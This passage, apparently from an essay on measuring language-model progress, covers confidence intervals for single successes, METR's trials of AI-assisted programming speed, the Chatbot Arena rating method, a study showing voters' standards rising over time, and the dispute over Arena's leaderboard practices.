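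That roughly agrees with Goedecke's estimate, and it is about as long as a model stays new. When he published his verdict on GPT-5, he was still deciding whether to try GPT-5.1-Codex or Gemini 3 Pro. Opinion online changes much faster. *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (Willison, 2026) reports that the supposedly best model changed five times in November 2025 alone, "depending mostly on vibes". Nobody could have used each model on real work long enough to justify all five changes.

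### One success at an impossible task

A single result can still be strong evidence if it is hard to produce by luck. In March 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. Unlike the answer to a yes-or-no question, the solution to such a problem is almost impossible to guess, and because the problem was open, the model could not simply have copied a published answer. Once someone has checked the solution, a single success shows that the model, with whatever help it had, can solve at least one problem of that difficulty.

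A single success shows very little about how often the model would succeed on similar tasks. After one success in one attempt, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. Ten successes in ten attempts would raise the lower end to 69%. Someone who wants to rely on the model for such tasks needs those further attempts, but they add little to the evidence that the model can do them.

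The number of people who tried also matters. If a model solves a hard problem in 1% of attempts and 500 people each try it once, independently, there is a 99% chance that at least one of them succeeds. That person can correctly report that the model is able to solve the problem, but the model will fail for most other users who try.

A newer model's success on a task shows progress only if the older model couldn't do the task, and testers often have little evidence for that. If the older model failed once, its true success rate could be as high as 97.5%. Three failures lower that limit to 71%, and ten lower it to 31%. A tester who remembers that "GPT-5 couldn't do this" should therefore run GPT-5 several more times, with a prompt as good as the one that worked for the newer model.

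### The reception of GPT-5

Goedecke recalls that when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, the mood was very negative and most people thought it was not a strong model. Three months later, he considered it very strong at programming tasks in which a model uses tools and works in a loop. He had come to prefer GPT-5-Codex for this work. It was slower than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but, in his experience, solved more of the hard problems.

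The measurements support his later view more than the early mood. On METR's newer set of tasks, GPT-5's time horizon was 77% longer than that of o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier (on the older set, 47% longer). The trend on the newer tasks implies an increase of about 82% over the same period. The margins of error are wide, and GPT-5's result helped determine the trend, but these figures don't suggest that progress had stopped.

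Testers also had evidence about programming in less than three months. By September 22, 2025, Willison had reported results from CompileBench, which tests whether models can turn source code, some of it decades old, into working programs. With up to three attempts per problem, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort and Claude Sonnet 4 each solved 93% of the problems, and Claude Opus 4.1 solved all of them.

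People who were disappointed may still have had good reason to be, since a model can match the existing trend and fall short of what its users had hoped for. Some were also reacting to the loss of GPT-4o, and because ChatGPT switched between models automatically, some may not have known which model had answered them.

Goedecke's change of mind is also limited evidence about the reliability of first impressions. His later praise is mainly for GPT-5-Codex, which was derived from GPT-5, rather than for the model people tried in August, and he is the only source here for both the early mood and its reversal. The case shows that a confident early consensus can be wrong about a model's strength, but not how often that happens.

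### Developers who felt faster

METR's 2025 randomised trial measured more directly how far impressions can be from the facts. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools, which at the time mostly meant Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Before they started, the programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, the tasks took them 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%.

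For a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, the programmers believed they had needed 80 minutes with it, but the trial's estimate was 119. They thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, even after weeks of using the tools on their own work.

METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, but both margins of error included no effect. METR thought these estimates were unreliable and probably understated the benefit. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part and others held back the tasks they expected AI to help with most.

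The trials compared working with AI to working without it, not one release with another. The difference between two successive models is usually smaller, so users will probably find it even harder to sense. The first trial was also small and covered open-source programming, which Goedecke points out often differs from what most programmers do. It does not show that people misjudge everything about a model. Programmers can more reliably tell whether a program runs than whether AI made an afternoon's work faster.

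### What to write down

To use an impression as evidence, the tester needs to record the date, exact model identifier, settings and full prompts, as for any other test. The tester also needs a prediction written beforehand and a record of every attempt. That record shows whether a success was typical, so it has to include failures and unposted drawings.

Willison's test of Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, comes close to this standard. He published the command he used, with the model's name, the prompt and the reasoning level, along with the drawings from all three levels. He also reran the older Kimi K3 at the same levels instead of relying on his memory of its earlier drawings. With one drawing per level, however, a reader cannot tell how much of the difference between the models is due to chance.

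Software can do much of the record-keeping for personal tests. In July 2026 Willison released smevals, a small program that runs such tests and records what each model did under each combination of settings. It stores the grades separately so that testers can regrade saved answers.

Testers leave out the prediction more often than any other part. It should include a number and define success, as in "The new model will solve at least six of these ten tasks, each of which the old model has failed three times. A task counts as solved only if the program runs without changes." A tester who writes this down before a release can't decide afterwards that four successes were impressive because the tasks were hard, or that eight were disappointing because the answers were dull.

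## Blind votes and judges whose standards rise

Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), a public website that opened in 2023, hides models' names so that voters can't favour a model for its reputation unless they recognise its style. A visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two models chosen by the site. The visitor votes for the left answer, the right answer, a tie or "both are bad", and only then learns the models' names. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, called the site the go-to place for "vibes-based evaluation". Each vote is still an informal judgment, but the site collects millions of them.

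### From votes to ratings

A model's share of wins depends on how strong its opponents are. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model i a positive strength πᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

Software finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. If model A beats B in three votes out of four, and B beats C in two out of three, strengths of 6, 2 and 1 fit both results. The formula then predicts that A would beat C 86% of the time (6/7), even if no voter has compared the two.

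Leaderboards usually convert strengths to the rating scale used in chess, where a model that leads by Δ points has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400)),

with a tie counting as half a win. A lead of 245 points gives an expected score of about 80%.

Only the differences between ratings matter, as on Ho and colleagues' capability scale. The ratings can show that voters prefer newer models to older ones, but not whether voters find any of them good enough. The "both are bad" votes seem to provide that information.

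### The same models, judged more harshly

In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested whether voters apply a constant standard. They took Chatbot Arena's public log of about 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 and, to exclude aliases, kept only the 1,260,967 votes in which both models were dated snapshots or had fixed open weights.

For each vote, they estimated the chance of "both are bad" as

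α + β × (months since May 2023),

where α is a separate constant for each pair of models. The slope β therefore reflects only how verdicts on the same two models changed over time. The table gives the monthly change in percentage points for each kind of vote. The last row counts only decisive votes, in which the voter picked one of the answers.

| Vote | May 2023 to August 2024 | January to August 2024 |
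|---|---|---|
| "Both are bad" | +1.71 | +1.91 |
| One answer wins | −1.62 | −1.96 |
| Tie | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Stronger model's share of decisive votes | +0.13 | 0.00 |

Voters rejected both answers 17.1% of the time on average, so a rise of 1.71 points a month is large. The pattern is also visible without a regression. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both May to October 2023 and February to August 2024, and "both are bad" became more common in all fourteen. Across these pairs combined, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

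Voters who chose an answer picked the stronger model about as often in August 2024 as in January. The change in its share had a margin of error of about ±1.9 points, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. Its share was less steady in 2023, falling by as much as 9.4 points in the first months, when there were few votes on a small set of early models, and recovering only partly.

The estimate of 1.71 points a month probably overstates the long-run pace. At that rate, the rise over fifteen months would total about 26 points, but the researchers' month-by-month estimates show a rise of only 17.8 points from May 2023 to August 2024. Of all the votes, 92% were cast in 2024, and a typical vote came from a pair that stayed on the site for only about two months, so the long trend depends on joining many short ones. Among the few pairs with votes spanning six months or more, the rise was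 1.10 points a month.

Meanwhile, the average rating of the models on the site rose by 245 points. Chen, Zheng and Zhu calculate that a model drawn from the August 2024 votes would score about 78% against one drawn from May 2023. This is slightly below the 80% expected when two models are exactly 245 points apart, because the researchers averaged over pairs with many different gaps, and very large gaps add little to the expected score. If half the pairs were 45 points apart and half were 445 points apart, the average gap would be 245 points, but the average score would be 75%.

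Yet across all votes on the site, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 19.4% to 20.6%, so measuring progress by that share would have shown none.

### Prompts, servers and the website

Chen, Zheng and Zhu assume that a voter rejects both answers when

max(q₁, q₂) < r,

where q₁ and q₂ are the quality of the two answers as the voter sees them, and r is the lowest quality the voter accepts. More rejections can mean that r has risen or that voters notice more flaws. But they can also mean that the answers got worse, because people asked harder questions, a host served the models differently, or the website changed. The researchers tested these explanations by adjusting for them or by using only part of the data.

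| Votes or adjustment | Monthly rise in "both are bad", in points |
|---|---|
| All votes on unchanged pairs | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for the prompt's language, subject and difficulty | 1.63 |
| Easy English prompts without follow-up questions | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic snapshots only | 1.41 |
| Open-weight models only | 2.12 |
| Models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 |
| Changes between one edit of the voting page and the next | 1.03 |
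| Final week left out | 1.56 |

The adjustment for difficulty uses labels that a single language model gave to all the prompts by the same written criteria, so "complex" should mean the same in both years. But the public log contains no prompt text, so the researchers could not check whether the easy prompts of 2024 resembled those of 2023. They came closest to repeating the same questions when they looked only at prompts that appeared very often. Scores on those prompts rose by 1.61 points a month, but with a margin of error of 1.9.

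The evidence that hosts served the models in the same way is weaker. Changing a model's hidden instructions or output limit usually changes the length of its answers, so the researchers checked 40 models for this. Only eight had stable lengths, including GPT-4's March and June 2023 snapshots. Answers from Llama 3 70B grew 5.9% longer each month, although its weights were fixed and the analysis adjusted for the opponent and for the prompt's length and whether the prompt was in English. Either the service or the kind of question must have changed. The rise of 1.16 points among the eight stable models is therefore more convincing than the higher figure for all models, although a service can also change without affecting length.

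Edits to the voting page do not appear to have caused the rise in the share of "both are bad" votes. Programmers edited the page's code 56 times during the period, eleven times substantially. At the eleven large edits, the share moved by an average of 1.6 points, up or down, the same as at 36 arbitrary dates. The share did jump in the last week of the log, when traffic surged, but the upward trend remains without that week.

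None of these explanations accounts for all of the rise, but several of the stricter tests put it closer to one point a month than to 1.71, so changes in the prompts or the service may account for some of it.

### The same voter, months apart

Verdicts could also become harsher because different people were voting. If enthusiasts used the site first and sceptics came later, rejections would rise even if nobody's standards changed. To test this, Chen, Zheng and Zhu compared each voter's earlier and later votes. Among 24,508 voters with votes at least a month apart, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. Among voters who judged the same pair of models again more than a month later, it rose by 2.30 points a month.

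The study identifies voters by network address, which the public log contains in scrambled form. Many people in an office or university can share one address, so some of the voters who seem to have become harsher may be two people, a mild judge followed by a stricter one. The comparison on the same pair of models is the most direct, but it uses only 11,642 votes from 1,292 addresses, less than 1% of the data, and its margin of error is about 1.3 points.

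Later newcomers were harsher too. On an address's first recorded vote, the chance of "both are bad" rose by 1.25 points for each month later that the address first appeared. The researchers conclude that people arrived with higher standards because they had already used better models elsewhere. But someone who votes from home after months of voting at work also counts as a newcomer. Experienced voters reject answers more often, so some of the rise could come from experienced voters using new addresses.

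The results fit the idea that people get used to better models and then expect more from all of them. A single strong answer doesn't seem to be enough to raise expectations, because voters who had just seen a strong model were no harsher in their next vote. The study can't show that better models caused the change, because the models' average rating rose at an almost constant rate over time, and other influences may have done the same. It also can't show whether voters expected more or read the answers more closely.

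The study is a preprint, and its votes end in August 2024, a year before GPT-5 came out, so it doesn't show whether standards kept rising at the same rate after that. Rising standards could still explain some complaints that a model has become worse, in addition to those caused by service faults that providers have confirmed.

### Subtracting the shift

If voters become harsher towards all models at about the same rate, an analyst can use unchanged models to estimate how much of a rise in rejections is due to the voters. Suppose voters reject both answers in 15% of votes involving one model in January and in 25% in June. The analyst estimates how much rejections rose over the same months across all pairs of other models that did not change. If that rise is 8 percentage points, the remaining 2 points of the model's 10-point rise may reflect a change in the model itself.

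Chen, Zheng and Zhu tried this on 18 unchanged models that each had at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. Before the correction, "both are bad" votes rose significantly for 17 of the models, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. A company that tracked each model separately would have concluded that nearly all of them had got worse. After the correction, the average rise was 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant upward trend, and one had a downward trend.

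A fault in a single model would still be visible after the correction, because the other pairs would not share it. But the method removes any effect shared by all models, including that of harder prompts, so its success shows that the shift was common to the models without showing that the voters caused it.

The correction also requires old models to stay available, because the reference pairs must receive votes in both periods. GPT-4's March 2023 snapshot was one of the steadiest models in the study, but OpenAI has since shut it down. A platform could instead use open-weight models, or save pairs of answers and show them to new voters years later, even if both models were gone. Chen, Zheng and Zhu note that fixed prompts and answers would be a stricter reference, since the questions could not change either.

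Rising standards can affect the ratings as well. The researchers counted "both are bad" as half a win for each model when calculating ratings. Suppose the stronger model of a pair wins two-thirds of decisive votes, 19% of all votes are ties, and "both are bad" rises from 15% to 29%. The stronger model's score falls from 61% to 59%, and the gap between the two ratings shrinks from 78 points to 61, even though voters who choose an answer prefer the stronger model as often as before. This way of counting barely affects the order of the models, since ratings calculated without ties were almost perfectly correlated with the main ones, but it can have more effect on the distances between models.

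### The dispute over Arena's rankings

In April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site's rankings were unreliable for other reasons. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses. LMArena answered in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

The best-known objection is that companies could test several unreleased versions of a model under code names, then publish only the best one's score. Singh and colleagues counted 27 such versions from Meta before its Llama 4 release and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. These counts are approximate because they identified the makers by asking the models. They found no academic laboratory doing this, although LMArena replied that any developer could, within the site's capacity.

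The highest of several noisy scores is too high on average, even if the versions are identical. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena objected that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that can choose among its scores benefits from this noise. With margins of about 21 points, as in this experiment, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average.

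The two sides disagree about how large the advantage is. The paper's simulations suggest large gains, but its figures are inconsistent. A summary gives about 100 points for ten versions, while the main text gives about 50 points for twenty. LMArena pointed out that the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. Its own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking as new people vote on the released model. That estimate is plausible because 3,000 votes leave less noise to exploit, but the later shrinkage helps only readers who wait for the new votes.

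LMArena also argued that testing helps companies find the version people like best, which benefits users too. Users benefit only if the company releases that version. Meta's Llama 4 entry in 2025 was an experimental model customised to please human judges. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer, and it promised to add the publicly available version.

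Singh and colleagues also objected that companies with more models on the site receive more of its prompts and votes, which they can use for training. They trained three versions of a small model with different amounts of Arena data. The version trained without any beat a Llama model 23.5% of the time on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site. The version trained with 70% Arena data won 49.9% of the time, but scored slightly lower on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge (65.9%, compared with 66.5%). LMArena replied that a language model had judged the ArenaHard answers, so the result doesn't show how much the training would raise a rating based on human votes. The experiment does show that a model can improve a lot on this kind of prompt without gaining general knowledge.

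The treatment of older models matters most for measuring progress over several years. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in votes, although the site officially listed only 47 as retired. The Bradley–Terry model uses shared opponents to compare language models that never faced each other, but it assumes that conditions stay the same across those matches. Conditions on the site changed, with Russian prompts, for example, growing from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that left the site in 2023 keeps a rating based on questions from 2023, even if it would have done much better or worse on later ones.

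The researchers simulated this with four invented models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D in 90% of contests on the first kind but in only 20% on the second. When the researchers retired D before shifting the mix of tasks, the final order of the models changed. Because the simulated differences were so extreme, the result shows that retiring models can distort a ranking, but not how much it distorted the real one.

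### What the platform has changed since

Arena has acted on several of the objections. It began a public list of retired models in June 2025, according to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that it began giving less weight to frequent match-ups in July 2025, and in September 2025 began marking a rating as preliminary if it relies on votes from before the model's release. Arena also added a filter for people whose voting patterns look arbitrary. The current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a developer whose model's score appears before release to confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. Arena removes the score if the released model differs.

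Arena has also changed how often models appear. In late 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* said that stronger models and those with uncertain ratings appeared more often. Arena now says that public models typically have equal chances of appearing, with some adjustments.

Companies may still test several unreleased versions and receive the results privately, so outsiders can't tell how many attempts preceded a published score. Arena also earns money by selling evaluations to the companies it ranks. In its 2025 policy, Arena promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard, but it now promises only portions of its data. That could make it harder to find out whether judges' standards kept rising after August 2024.

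Some improvements make old and new votes less comparable. Since May 2026, Arena has counted votes from ordinary chats in which it replaces the chosen model with two anonymous ones. Arena says these chats involve longer and harder prompts. It also says it uses only votes for one answer or the other, so the new votes don't show how often people rejected both. Arena found that voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had been using. It now corrects for both biases.

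Sometimes Arena discards old votes. In July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's ratings on several leaderboards using only votes cast from July 1, the day the model returned with its new safety filter.

### Claims about progress that votes support

Votes are most reliable for comparing models that people judged in the same months. GPT-6 Astra joined Arena's main text leaderboard on September 11, 2026, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on October 2. If voters clearly preferred one of them in October, and there were enough votes, that is good evidence that the site's users liked its answers better, because they judged both models on the same mix of prompts and by the same standards. A model can still win votes with a clearer or friendlier answer that is no more correct.

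A comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra is less certain, because it passes through many models and several changes in the prompts and voting rules. Voters have repeatedly preferred newer models, so the direction of progress is fairly clear, but a gap of several hundred points between models from different years is only a rough estimate. The share of rejected answers and other ratings of whether an answer is good enough are not comparable across years without a correction, since the same score may reflect a different standard.

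Arena could make comparisons over time more reliable by permanently keeping some unchanged open-weight models in its votes. It would need models from every generation, because a new model should already beat one rated 800 points lower 99% of the time, and an even better release could hardly raise that rate.
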